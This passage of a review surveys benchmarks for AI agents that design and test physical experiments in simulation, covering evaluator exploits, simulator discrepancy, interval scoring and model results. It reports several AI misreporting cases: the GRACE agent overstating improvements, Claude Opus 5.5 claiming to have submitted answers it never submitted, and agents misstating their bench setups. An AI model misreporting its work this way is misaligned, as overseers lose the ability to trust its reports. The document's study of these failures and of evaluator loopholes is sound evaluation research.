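- A task about a curved guide asked the agent to match a hidden design that was supposed to filter out some wavelengths. In a quarter of cases the hidden design filtered nothing, so any guide that let the whole beam through passed.

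Before using a new kind of task, they now try to solve it without a model. They look for one fixed design that passes many cases, try rules that copy numbers from the prompt, and apply each case's solution to all the others. If a fixed design might pass more than 20 percent of cases, allowing for statistical uncertainty, they reject the task. The curved guide task passed this test because many different transparent designs worked, but no single one worked often. They found the problem only by looking at the variety of designs that had passed.

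The same precaution would make sense for any benchmark of experiment plans. If a standard textbook layout passes most of the tasks, a high score mainly shows that the agent knows that layout.

### A leak that counted as signal

The most dramatic failure in *NeutronGym* involved a small-angle scattering instrument. Two pinholes narrow the neutron beam before it reaches the sample. A few neutrons scatter off the sample and land around the centre of the detector, while a piece of absorbing material, the beamstop, blocks the much stronger beam that goes straight through. The task was to get as many scattered neutrons as possible onto the detector.

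Opening both pinholes fully made the beam wider than the beamstop, so unscattered neutrons passed around its edges and the program counted them as signal. This one fixed setting passed 8 of 25 test cases, once with 11,992 times the target intensity. The ordinary search program that Ding and Do used to set the targets had produced the same kind of leak in 22 of its 35 stored best designs.

The simulator correctly calculated where the neutrons went. A real detector would count them too, but they carry no information about the sample. The score was flawed because it rewarded total counts, when the experimenter wanted scattered neutrons. The exploit came from a search program and a test with fixed settings, not from an AI agent, so it shows that the flaw was easy to find but not that language models look for such flaws.

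An upper limit on the width of the detected pattern does not rule out an oversized beam, because the leaked neutrons pile up near the centre and make the pattern narrower. To close the gap, Ding and Do set a lower limit as well. They also added a geometric check that runs before the simulation and rejects any design whose direct beam is wider than the beamstop.

Another of their defences uses a conservation law. Mirrors and pinholes can't pack neutrons more densely into a given area, range of directions and range of wavelengths than the source does. This puts a ceiling on the intensity at a detector:

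I ≤ Φ A Ω Δλ

Here Φ is the brightness of the source, A the area that accepts neutrons, Ω the range of directions and Δλ the range of wavelengths. The program rejects designs that exceed the ceiling by more than 10 percent, without needing a reference design. But the ceiling could not have stopped the leak, because the leaked neutrons did come through the pinholes and so broke no conservation law.

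Momeni and colleagues use a similar principle for light. A device without an amplifier can't give out more light than it receives, so their evaluators reject results whose total output exceeds about 101 percent of the input. They also require the light inside the simulated device to have almost died away before the calculation ends, because stopping early can give a false value for transmission. These checks help catch designs that look good only because of a numerical error. In two extra tasks, they openly encouraged agents to attack the evaluator, and in the completed runs the agents declined or stopped. They consider this too small a test to show that the evaluators would withstand a determined attack.

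A design can also pass by luck. McStas follows a limited number of neutrons, so its results vary with the random numbers it uses, and a search that keeps the best of many attempts tends to keep the lucky ones. When Ding and Do graded 230 passing guide designs again with three new sets of random numbers, 80 percent passed every time and 5 percent failed every time. Most of the designs that failed had been close to the edge of the tolerance. Repeating the simulation with new random numbers or following more neutrons guards against lucky passes and takes little extra computing.

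### Apparatus tested by using it

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026) lets agents decide what a device is for, a decision that experts make in the benchmarks above. Each agent explores a simulated room where one law of physics may differ from the real one, and it can build equipment to investigate. The physics comes from MuJoCo, an engine for simulating rigid objects, joints and contacts.

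In one room, GPT-6 Astra built a flat weighing pan to compare two balls, but an unexplained force pushed one of them north and it rolled off. The agent added walls and let the pan move further up and down, and then got steady readings. A reviewer who checked only whether the parts fitted together might well have approved the first pan. The flaw showed up in the simulator because the agent used the pan to take a measurement.

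Being able to build equipment seems to help with discovery. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law, with adequate evidence, in 16.7 percent of runs when it could build and in 4.8 percent when it could not. These percentages fit 7 of 42 runs and 2 of 42, so chance could account for the difference. The other 11 models made no discoveries, even though several built working equipment in every room.

GPT-6 Astra failed in 48 percent of its attempts to build equipment, and the other models that tried failed in 64 to 89 percent. GPT-6 Astra also reviewed each design before the engine accepted it, and it may have favoured designs like its own. The score covers discovery of the law, not the quality of the equipment, so these results are weaker evidence about apparatus design than those from the photonic and neutron benchmarks.

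### A trusted engine with the wrong detector in it

A fixed physics engine is not the same as a fixed simulation. The agent in *GRACE* (February 2026) uses established programs for particle physics, but it decides what to put in them, and no independent evaluator checks the result. It starts with quick, approximate models and moves to slower ones when the task needs more detail:

| Level | Method | Relative cost |
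| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Simulated collisions, with formulas for the detector's response | 1 |
| 1 | The same, with fuller reconstruction of the particles | 5 |
| 2 | Geant4, which follows each particle through the detector | 50 |
| 3 | The full chain, including individual photons of light | 500 |

This is a sensible use of computing time, since a quick model can rule out poor designs before the slower one runs. Moving up a level improves the physics but does not correct a wrong description of the detector.

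The researchers gave the agent a paper on DarkSide-50, a dark matter detector filled with liquid argon, and told it to extract the design but not the measured performance. The agent simulated 75 light sensors, although the real detector has 38, and found a yield of 1,479 detected photons per megaelectronvolt of energy, compared with a real yield of about 8,000. For ProtoDUNE, a neutrino detector, the agent again simulated 75 sensors, but they were a different type from the light guides and light traps in the real detector. It got 653 photons per megaelectronvolt, compared with a measured value of 1.9.

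One yield is about five times too low and the other more than 300 times too high, and both come from the most detailed level of simulation. Some of the gap may come from differences in where the light started or how the experimenters defined the yield. But Geant4 simulates only the detector it is given, and in both cases that was not the detector in the paper. The number 75 appears in both simulations, which suggests a default setting, and *GRACE* reports that the ProtoDUNE run had trouble with generic defaults.

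The agent also proposed improvements, which *GRACE* presents as consistent with the real experiments' upgrades because the proposals and the upgrades both called for collecting more light. For DarkSide-50, raising the number of sensors from 75 to 100 tripled the simulated light at the highest energy. A third more sensors should collect roughly a third more light, so the tripling looks like an error. The agent's checks are supposed to flag light yields that differ from expectation by more than a factor of two, but it reported the tripling as an improvement. For ProtoDUNE, the agent scaled the light up by a third without simulating the larger detector.

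The agent can misreport simulation output even when the output is correct. It compared a single crystal for measuring electron energies with an arrangement of crystal towers, and reported that the towers improved the average resolution by 38.7 percent, from 2.26 to 1.38 percent. But the three values it lists for the single crystal average 1.91 percent, so the improvement was about 28 percent. At the highest energy, the towers had a worse resolution than the single crystal, 1.31 percent against 0.95 percent. PHYSDESIGNBENCH avoids such mistakes because its evaluator also computes the final scores.

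### How complete the physics is

An evaluator that agents cannot change calculates the numbers from each submitted design, using the same physics for every agent. If it is well tested, it should not produce the contradictions found in Aṇubuddhi's simulations, such as more triple coincidences than the photon pairs could supply. But the calculation includes only the effects that the experts put in, and these vary from task to task, even within one benchmark.

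For example, Momeni and colleagues test whether designs for two circuits that mix several beams of light tolerate manufacturing errors. They simulate each design at 12 combinations of fabrication deviations, 11 wavelengths and 5 settings, 660 cases in all. But the evaluator simulates only the planned dimensions for two quantum circuits made of similar parts and for several of the published devices. A pass is some evidence that a design tolerates manufacturing errors only if the evaluator simulated those errors.

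Ding and Do say their neutron tasks assume perfect detectors, no background radiation and no gravity. Gravity probably matters little here. A neutron with a wavelength of 5.4 ångströms travels at about 730 metres a second and falls about 2 millimetres in 15 metres, while the guides are 10 to 90 millimetres wide and the tasks grade only the horizontal shape of the beam. Leaving out background is more serious for an instrument that measures weak scattering, because stray neutrons could hide the signal and the simulation would not show this for any choice of pinholes.

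The published performance that agents try to match can also be simulated. The original waveguide crossing's loss of 0.038 decibels, for example, comes from a simulation, so an agent that equalled it would have matched another simulated result.

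## Tests in which the simulator is wrong or leaves something out

The photonic and neutron benchmarks treat their simulators as the truth. Two other benchmarks from late 2026 test how agents cope when a simulator or a textbook model is wrong. SciResearch-Eval gives the agent a simulator that may be faulty, and EmbodiedLab uses an apparatus that departs from the textbook in ways the agent can discover only by measuring.

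### Why a good fit can hide a wrong simulator

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the gap between a simulator and reality its own term:

measurement = simulator(settings, parameters) + discrepancy(settings) + noise

The settings are what the experimenter chooses, such as the power of a heater. The parameters are fixed properties of the apparatus that nobody knows exactly, such as how well a material conducts heat. Noise changes from one reading to the next and averages out over many readings. The discrepancy is the error that the simulator makes even with the right parameters. It recurs in every repeat measurement, so averaging does not remove it. *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) explains that the original equation also multiplies the simulator by an unknown scale factor. O'Hagan's later versions omit this factor.

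People usually set a simulator's parameters by adjusting them until its output matches the measurements. If they ignore the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, the fitted values shift to compensate for it. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator has one parameter, the efficiency β, and predicts βx. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as effort increases, so the machine delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). With unlimited data, the fitted efficiency is 0.605 if the measurements cover efforts from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 if they cover efforts from 2 to 6. More data reduces the estimate's uncertainty without correcting this error. With 91 measurements in the higher range, the estimate is 0.528 with an uncertainty of 0.007, so the true value is 17 times that uncertainty away.

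Between efforts of 2 and 6, where the data are, the fitted line stays within 11 percent of the work the machine actually delivers. At an effort of 20, the line predicts 10.6 units of work, but the machine delivers 6.5.

*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, a 2020 review, reports a similar case with real data. The estimated discrepancy between an epidemic simulator and reality is almost zero when only the first 20 weeks of data are used. The error appears only with data up to week 42, because the simulator keeps predicting infections after the epidemic has died out.

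Putting the discrepancy term back into the fit is not enough to recover the true parameters, because for any choice of parameters there is some discrepancy that matches the data exactly. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that the term corrected predictions within the range of the data. They recovered the true parameters only when they also supplied realistic knowledge of the discrepancy. For the machine, this could be that the loss to friction is zero at zero effort and increases with effort.

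An experimenter can also take measurements where the discrepancy between the simulator and reality is small. O'Hagan's best estimates came from measurements at low effort, though the signal is weaker there and noise matters more.

### A heated plate and a faulty simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests whether an agent can find three properties of a plate: how easily heat flows through it, how much heat it stores, and how fast its rear face loses heat to the air. The agent gets a simulator, data from one heating experiment and permission to run four more. It chooses the heater's power and duration and the positions of the thermometers for those four. For each property, it reports a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. It also predicts a reading from an experiment it may not run, at three times the permitted power and duration.

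The "real" plate is also a simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the exact answers. In many tasks the plate includes an effect that the agent's simulator lacks: conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, radiation from the front face, or heat loss through the sides. In one task with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect but gives a conductivity 12 percent too low. The misfit is a sign of the error, because it follows a pattern and reaches about 25 times the noise.

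About 30 percent of the tasks are controls with nothing wrong, so an agent cannot do well by distrusting every simulator.

### Scoring a stated range

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the truth. An agent that judges its own uncertainty correctly has a coverage of about 95 percent when it states 95 percent ranges. But an agent could also get high coverage from ranges too wide to be useful, so Weston and colleagues use an interval score as well:

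score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, and lower scores are better. Because of the factor of 40, an honest 95 percent range gives the best expected score. Moving the upper end of a range outwards by a small step adds one step to the width, but takes 40 steps off the penalty if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of that is above 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability on each side.

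If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses the true value, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

Earlier language models were overconfident even when no simulator was involved. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models to estimate the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99 percent confidence ranges contained the answer about 65 percent of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed the result. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time at 90 percent confidence and 64 percent of the time at 99 percent confidence.

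Epstein and colleagues could correct this by checking the models on 500 questions with known answers and widening all later ranges by an amount calculated from the misses. The correction is guaranteed to work only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A laboratory with a new kind of apparatus has no set of known answers to check against.

### Routine checks and missing physics

The table shows coverage for three of the nine models in SciResearch-Eval and omits the controls. The tasks fall into six families, and the last two rows belong to the same family.

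| What is wrong | What the agent should do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data cannot separate the properties | Report wide ranges or run a better experiment | 97% | 100% | 88% |
| Simulator's steps are too coarse | Refine them before blaming the physics | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Physics is missing | Notice this and allow for it | 84% | 58% | 40% |
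| Physics is missing, and the task asks for actual physical properties | The same | 97% | 66% | 39% |
| Steps are too coarse and physics is missing | Refine the steps, then allow for the physics | 99% | 72% | 41% |
| Several simulators offered, one right | Choose the right one | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Several simulators offered, none right | Recognise that none fits | 96% | 30% | 19% |

Opus 5.5 makes no mistakes where a routine check is enough, such as rerunning the simulation with finer steps or comparing the available simulators. It does much worse when the simulator leaves out physics and no replacement is available. The last row is based on only three tasks, but the rows above it show the same weakness.

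The fourth row covers tasks that included an instruction to allow for "any inadequacy of the supplied model". This instruction did not reliably help. Compared with the tasks in the third row, Opus 5.5 did somewhat better and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did somewhat worse.

The next table covers all nine models on the 38 tasks with missing physics. "Names the effect" is the share of runs in which the agent's conclusions correctly identified what the simulator lacked. Two language models judged this without knowing which model had written the conclusions.

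| Model | Names the effect, default | Coverage, default | Interval score, default | Coverage, highest effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 99% | 0.020 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 94% | 0.037 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 62% | 0.77 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25% | 56% | 0.75 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 49% | 1.35 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 39% | 1.39 | 45% |
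| Qwen3.8-27B | 14% | 38% | 1.43 | not run |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 22% | 2.07 | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 20% | 1.76 | 17% |

### Diagnosing the fault and correcting for it

The ability to name the fault was separate from the ability to get the right answer. When Opus 5.5 correctly named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value 77 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Astra when it failed to name the effect. Astra named heat loss through the sides in only 1 of 33 runs, yet its ranges on those tasks contained the true value 85 percent of the time.

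Astra succeeded by choosing its experiments well. In one development task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature but was constant in the simulator. The agent had to report the conductivity at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus 5.5 heated the plate hard every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Extrapolating linearly from its two fits to zero heating would have given 0.71. Astra also ran experiments with gentler heating and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

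Astra measured at settings where the discrepancy term in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation is close to zero. Gentle heating keeps the conductivity nearly constant, and a short experiment ends before much heat reaches the sides. Across the tasks with missing physics, Astra ran an experiment at half the initial power or less in 70 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for Opus 5.5. Astra's final answers came from data that the simulator fitted to within 1.4 times the noise. For Opus 5.5, the typical misfit was 21 times the noise, so it could have seen from its own results that the simulator did not match the experiment.

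Astra's ranges were no wider than those of Opus 5.5, but its typical error was about 0.2 percent, compared with 17 percent for Opus 5.5. Weston and colleagues also told the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges to allow for errors in the simulator, but neither coverage nor scores changed. When they described Astra's strategy instead, interval scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Coverage rose by at most 7 percentage points, because the models narrowed their ranges as their estimates improved. Describing the strategy solved the changing-conductivity problem for Opus and Sonnet, since gentle heating is enough there. It did not help with the glued joint, which requires thermometers on either side.

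More reasoning greatly helped some models. At its highest setting, Opus 5.5 named the missing effect in 93 percent of runs and its interval score improved 23-fold, though it wrote about 76,000 tokens (word fragments) per run instead of 3,500. It still rarely heated gently, and improved mainly by choosing which of its data to trust. Qwen3.8 wrote 70,000 tokens per run by default, but its coverage was 38 percent. The older and smaller models gained almost nothing from higher settings. High effort also caused a new problem, because in 33 of 198 runs at the highest setting, Opus 5.5 reached the text limit without ever submitting an answer. In 16 of those runs, it stated that it had submitted one.

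The wrong properties did not make the predictions wrong. In every run with missing physics, the forbidden experiment's reading fell within the range given by Astra or the current Claude model. This is a better result than O'Hagan's warnings about new settings would suggest, although a wide range is more likely to contain the reading. It also means a correct prediction for one apparatus is poor evidence that the agent has understood the material. Someone who used the same wrong conductivity to design a heat sink would carry the error into the design.

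### Designs made without an experiment

SciResearch-Eval hides errors in the simulator's physics. A plan can also fail because nobody knows the true values of the parts. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *EmbodiedLab*, a simulated laboratory where an agent controls a robot arm and reads instruments through cameras. In 30 of its 35 tasks, the agent has to determine a quantity, make a prediction or set up the apparatus to a specification. In the other five, it has to get the best result the apparatus allows.

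For those five tasks, Gao and colleagues calculated how well a design could do without any experiment. They derived each design from the textbook model and the information on the task card. Where the card gave no value, they used the middle of the stated range. They then scored each design with the true values, assuming it was built perfectly.

| Task | Design | Succeeds | Result relative to the best known |
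| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truss bridge | Strongest bridge for mid-range material strengths | 20% | 0.77 |
| Chemical reaction | Best conditions for mid-range reaction rates | 10% | 0.78 |
| Vibration absorber | Standard tuning formula with nominal values | 0% | 0.62 |
| Active filter | Best standard circuit for nominal parts and an ideal amplifier | 0% | 0.59 |
| Coupling a laser into a fibre | Matched lens, mirrors left as found | 0% | 0.00 |

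The filter has to block high frequencies and pass low ones evenly, with variations of at most 0.5 decibels. The nominal design blocks high frequencies as well as the best standard circuit does. With the true component values, though, its response to low frequencies varied by more than 0.5 decibels every time. A design based on the card's more realistic amplifier model did no better.

For the fibre, the textbook choice of lens would have succeeded 60 percent of the time with a perfectly aligned and focused beam. But the mirrors start out misaligned, so the beam misses the fibre's core, as also happens on real optical tables. For the reaction, Gao and colleagues also searched for the single set of conditions that worked best across all instances. It succeeded on 10 percent of them, no more than the textbook design, because the reaction rates differ between instances.

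On average, 6 percent of these designs succeeded. A simulation based on the same textbook models and nominal values would probably have approved most of them, so nearly all of its approvals would have been false passes. The 6 percent rate does not apply to experiment plans in general, because Gao and colleagues deliberately left out some instances that needed no exploration and set the pass threshold close to the best possible result. In the reaction task, for example, a design must reach 98 percent of the reference yield, so one that reaches 78 percent fails even though it makes the product. The designs also came from the researchers' own calculations, so they show the limits of the public information, no matter who uses it.

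### Simulating the spread in the parts

A simulation can allow for parts that differ from their labels. A simple low-pass filter, made of a resistor R and a capacitor C, has a cutoff frequency of 1/(2πRC), which is 1,592 hertz for 10 kilohms and 10 nanofarads. If the resistor may be off by 5 percent and the capacitor by 10 percent, the real cutoff could be anywhere from 1,378 hertz (13 percent too low), when both are at their highest values, to 1,861 hertz (17 percent too high), when both are at their lowest.

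These extremes are rare because both parts have to be at their limits in the same direction. A program can estimate the share of builds that would work by drawing a random value for each part, calculating the cutoff, checking it against the requirement and repeating this many times. If every value within the two ranges is equally likely, about 87 percent of builds come within 10 percent of the planned cutoff. A thousand simulated builds would estimate this share to within about 2 percentage points.

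The estimate depends on the assumed spread in component values. Capacitors from one batch may all have low values, and then drawing each value independently gives the wrong share. The estimate also depends on the simulated circuit matching the one on the bench. Suppose the instrument that reads the filter's output has a resistance of 100 kilohms, and the simulation leaves that resistance out. The instrument raises the cutoff of every build by 10 percent, so only about half of the builds meet the requirement, but the simulation would still give 87 percent even if it ran a million builds.

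*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) likewise points out that methods that pass uncertain inputs through a simulator do not account for wrong or missing science. Random variation mainly helps with two of the conditions for a simulated pass to carry over to the bench, uncertain inputs and build tolerance. It would probably have exposed the fragile filter in EmbodiedLab.

### What agents did when they could measure

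In EmbodiedLab, agents can measure the parts and try several designs. Gao and colleagues' reference program, which used the same robot interface and no hidden values, met the target on every instance they tried. Controlling the arm without help, Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 30 percent of its runs on the five design tasks, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in 10 percent each, and the other four agents in none. Help with depth perception and path planning raised the top three agents' success rates to 40, 20 and 20 percent. These rates come from few runs, since there were only five tasks.

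Every successful run departed from the textbook design, so measurement helped when agents did it. In 66 percent of runs, the agent never measured a design of its own, and in 80 percent it measured at most one. In about half of the failed runs that agents ended themselves, they left more than a third of the budget unused. Agents also lost track of what they had built, and in 43 percent of the submitted runs they misstated the configuration on the bench.

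Much of the failure came from poor control of the robot arm. On five of the measurement tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the arm with commands that always worked, and Astra's success rate rose from 20 to 90 percent. Giving Astra the method and formulas instead made no difference. When agents received the instrument readings as text, they calculated the right answer at least 96 percent of the time. The low scores on the design tasks are therefore weak evidence that the agents chose their designs badly, though stopping early with budget left is a failure of judgement.

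### Faults that nobody planted

SciResearch-Eval gives good evidence that the strongest models can notice when a simulator is faulty and choose measurements that the fault doesn't spoil, and that many other models cannot, or need much more reasoning to do so. But Weston and colleagues chose faults that they describe as the classic pitfalls of the method, so an agent that already knows those pitfalls has an advantage. Each of the four missing effects also becomes harmless under some combination of power, duration and thermometer position. A real apparatus may have a fault that nobody has identified, or one that is present at every setting the experimenter can reach.

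Frochte and Schmidt (2026) came across one such fault by accident in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. They gave agents descriptions and measurements of devices and asked for simulators in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched all the measurements with errors close to the noise level, including those from five experiments the agent never saw. But the model created energy, turning 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy into 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

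In a motor of this kind, the same constant links current to torque and speed to voltage. The agent had fitted it as two separate numbers, one nearly twice the other, and compensated with values for the battery's voltage, resistance and inductance that were too low by a factor of about 1.87. More measurements of the same kind could not have revealed the mistake, because the errors cancel in everything the experiment records. Comparing input power with output power reveals it immediately. Frochte and Schmidt added this check after deliveries raised questions that their earlier checks had not resolved.

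The models were also tested on altered versions of the devices. Where the original data did not determine the law of friction, only 6 of the 19 models that had passed on the original device still matched the altered one to the required accuracy.

Many other failures were easier to see. Nine of the tested language models could get a simulator's error down to the noise level on at least one task. Of those models' 58 failed runs on the simulated devices, 39 ended with a simulator that did not fit even the data the agent had used to tune it. The task stated the noise level, so dividing the simulator's error by it would have exposed the problem. In about half of these 39 runs, the agent mentioned the misfit in its report but delivered the simulator anyway.

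## Virtual laboratories built from real measurements

Records of real experiments contain faults that nobody introduced on purpose. In one project behind *TwinLab-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2026, a protein reading that seemed to come from cells came from the soap in the buffer. A benchmark that takes its readings from records includes such faults automatically, whereas the designers of a simulated laboratory such as EmbodiedLab have to think of each one themselves.

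When an agent asks for an experiment the laboratory never ran, the benchmark has to estimate what the instrument would have measured. The simplest method is interpolation, which calculates a value from the measured points on either side.

### Estimating a reading between measured points

Suppose an experimenter drives a small vibrating device at ten frequencies and records how strongly it responds:

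| Frequency (kHz) | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

These numbers follow a standard resonance curve, R = 1/(1 + ((f − 150)/20)²), where f is the frequency in kilohertz. A program that replays the data has only the ten points. For a frequency f between neighbouring points f₁ and f₂, with responses R₁ and R₂, it draws a straight line:

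R = R₁ + (R₂ − R₁)(f − f₁)/(f₂ − f₁)

At 136 kHz this gives 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.68. The real device would give 0.67, so the estimate is very good.

Suppose the device has a second resonance at 165 kHz, as tall as the first but only 0.6 kHz wide at half its height. It adds less than 0.004 to each of the ten measurements, too little to notice. At 165 kHz the real device's response is 1.64, but the interpolated reading is 0.65. An agent that sweeps the virtual device in steps of 0.1 kHz sees a straight line from 160 to 170 kHz and could reasonably conclude that there is no second peak.

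The error of straight-line interpolation is at most h²M/8, where h is the spacing of the points and M is the largest second derivative of the true curve, a measure of how sharply it bends. For the broad resonance alone, this limit is about 0.06. Adding the narrow resonance raises it to about 280, which is too large to be useful. The ten points are also not enough to work out M.

The measurements do not show how the device responds outside the measured range. Extending the line through the last two points to 230 kHz gives a response of −0.05, which is impossible. Fitting the resonance formula to the data gives a plausible value of 0.06, but this is only right if the device has no other resonance above the measured range. The estimate then depends on the physical model, as it would in any simulation.

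### Recorded devices as virtual instruments

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* uses this method for 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics. Physicists contributed measurements of real devices, and a language model wrote a driver for each that looks to the agent like a laboratory instrument. When the agent sets a gate voltage or a magnetic field, the driver interpolates between stored measurements and returns a reading. In one task, the agent measures voltage against current at several temperatures and must find the temperature at which voltage rises as the cube of current, which marks a superconducting transition.

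The researchers compared the virtual instruments with the original data, and 35 of the 37 had errors below 1 percent of the measured range. Most had an error of zero because they draw straight lines between measured points, so they reproduce those points exactly. The resonance example would also pass this test, despite its missing peak. The researchers point out that the test does not validate readings between the measured points. In one large microscope map, some test points were not on the stored grid, and the error was 2.4 percent. The only device based on a fitted formula had an error of 11 percent on one output, partly because the researchers had added noise.

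The virtual instruments also leave out drift and hysteresis, in which a reading depends on the settings that came before it. Measurement time carries no penalty, so an agent has no reason to prefer a quick, informative measurement to a slow one.

A language model graded each run from 0 to 4 using an expert-checked rubric. A 4 means a complete and correct attempt, a 2 means partial credit with significant gaps, and a 0 means no meaningful attempt or a fundamentally wrong one. Ten combinations of model and agent software made five attempts at each task, 1,850 runs in all, and averaged 1.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 2.22, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 1.52. Several generations of models have appeared since. A second grading model gave the same score in 79 percent of the 207 runs it checked and gave slightly higher scores overall.

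Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5 percent of the missing rubric points, while errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36 percent. When the researchers gave agents a clean dataset and asked only for the analysis, Opus 4.6 met 79 percent of the analysis criteria instead of 46 percent. This change removed both the long measurement session and any mistakes in the agent's own data, so the result doesn't show which had lowered the score more.

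### How TwinLab-Bench answers a new request

A virtual instrument of this kind has a fixed set of controls, whereas the agents in *TwinLab-Bench* can ask for whole experiments in ordinary language. They choose the actions, materials, settings, order and number of repeats. Together, the laboratories support more than 100 types of action.

The benchmark has 52 tasks: 20 from the physical sciences, 20 from the life sciences and 12 from engineering. All but three are based directly on one laboratory's records, such as notebooks, raw instrument files and published datasets. Each of these tasks starts at a chosen moment in the record and gives the agent what the laboratory had at that point. What the laboratory found later is the hidden answer. In 37 of the 52 tasks, the agent decides which of the laboratory's conclusions hold. In the others, it finds the cause of a failure or works out a procedure.

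A second language model plays the laboratory, and handles each request in three steps:

1. It searches the laboratory's files for relevant measurements, often combining several records.
2. If the laboratory tried the same condition on comparable material, the model takes the recorded value. Otherwise it runs a calculator, a small program based on that laboratory's data. Some calculators draw again from the recorded measurements, and others fit a physical model to them.
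3. It writes the result in the format of the real instrument. Separate samples get random noise that matches the scatter in the laboratory's own repeat measurements.

If neither the record nor the scientific literature constrains the answer, the agent is told that the simulation cannot answer its request and pays nothing.

Calculators may go slightly beyond the recorded conditions if the researchers have written down a reason, usually from the literature. In a task on oyster metabolism, the calculator divides the metabolic rate by an assumed factor of 3.52 for every 10 degrees of cooling below 26 °C, so the rate at 16 °C is 28 percent of the rate at 26 °C. With a factor of 2.0, which the researchers consider equally plausible, it would be 50 percent.

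### Testing the virtual laboratory

The researchers first replayed 63 requests from 12 tasks, making each request twice. The answers were already in the records. A language model that had only the task description gave readings that deviated from the record 41 percent of the time. The rate was 14 percent when the model had the laboratory's raw files, and 2 percent for the full system with its rules and calculators.

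In a harder test, the researchers hid some recorded conditions and had the calculators rebuilt without them. The median error was 0.74 percent for conditions between the remaining points and 2.47 percent for conditions outside their range. In a second round, the researchers hid all the data for one of four milk proteins used to coat microscope slides, and the rebuilt calculator predicted the filaments' average gliding speed on that protein to within 0.6 percent.

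Over both rounds, 19 of the 29 hidden readings (66 percent) fell within twice the scatter of repeat measurements. If normal random scatter were the only source of disagreement, about 95 percent would have. The calculators therefore add some error, though little here. The test covered only three tasks, and in each the calculators extend a quantity along a continuous variable, so it provides little evidence about conditions where a reading changes abruptly.

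In a third test, the researchers replaced the assumptions that went beyond the record in six tasks with equally plausible ones. This changed between 12 and 44 percent of the calculators' outputs. The verdict switched between pass and fail in 2 of 12 direct comparisons. Agents often reached their conclusions without using the altered readings. In the oyster task, the new factor multiplied one reading on the expert's route by 1.7, but the agents took another route, where readings changed by at most 8 percent. A radiocarbon dating task was more sensitive to these assumptions, because its correct conclusion depends on the size of a residue that the calculator had to extrapolate.

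The model that simulates the laboratory is given the hidden answer so that its readings agree with it, but this means the model could reveal it. An audit of 7,808 replies found one that stated a hidden cause without being asked, and that run scored zero. The tested models might also have memorized the published studies. To check, the researchers changed the true cause of the problem in some tasks and left the agent's starting files the same. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new cause.

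### Results by model

A third language model compares the agent's report with the hidden answer and scores it from 0 to 100. It also checks whether the agent obtained evidence for its conclusions. A report that falls short on any core item scores zero, so an agent with a mean score of 45 succeeded on roughly half the tasks and failed the rest. The table shows seven of the 13 models, all at high reasoning effort.

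| Model | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Engineering | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 47.6 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 14.0 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 |

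The tasks are solvable, since the route taken from each laboratory's own records scores 97.8 on average. They also require experiments. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of the 33 tasks whose starting files lacked the decisive data when they had no budget for experiments.

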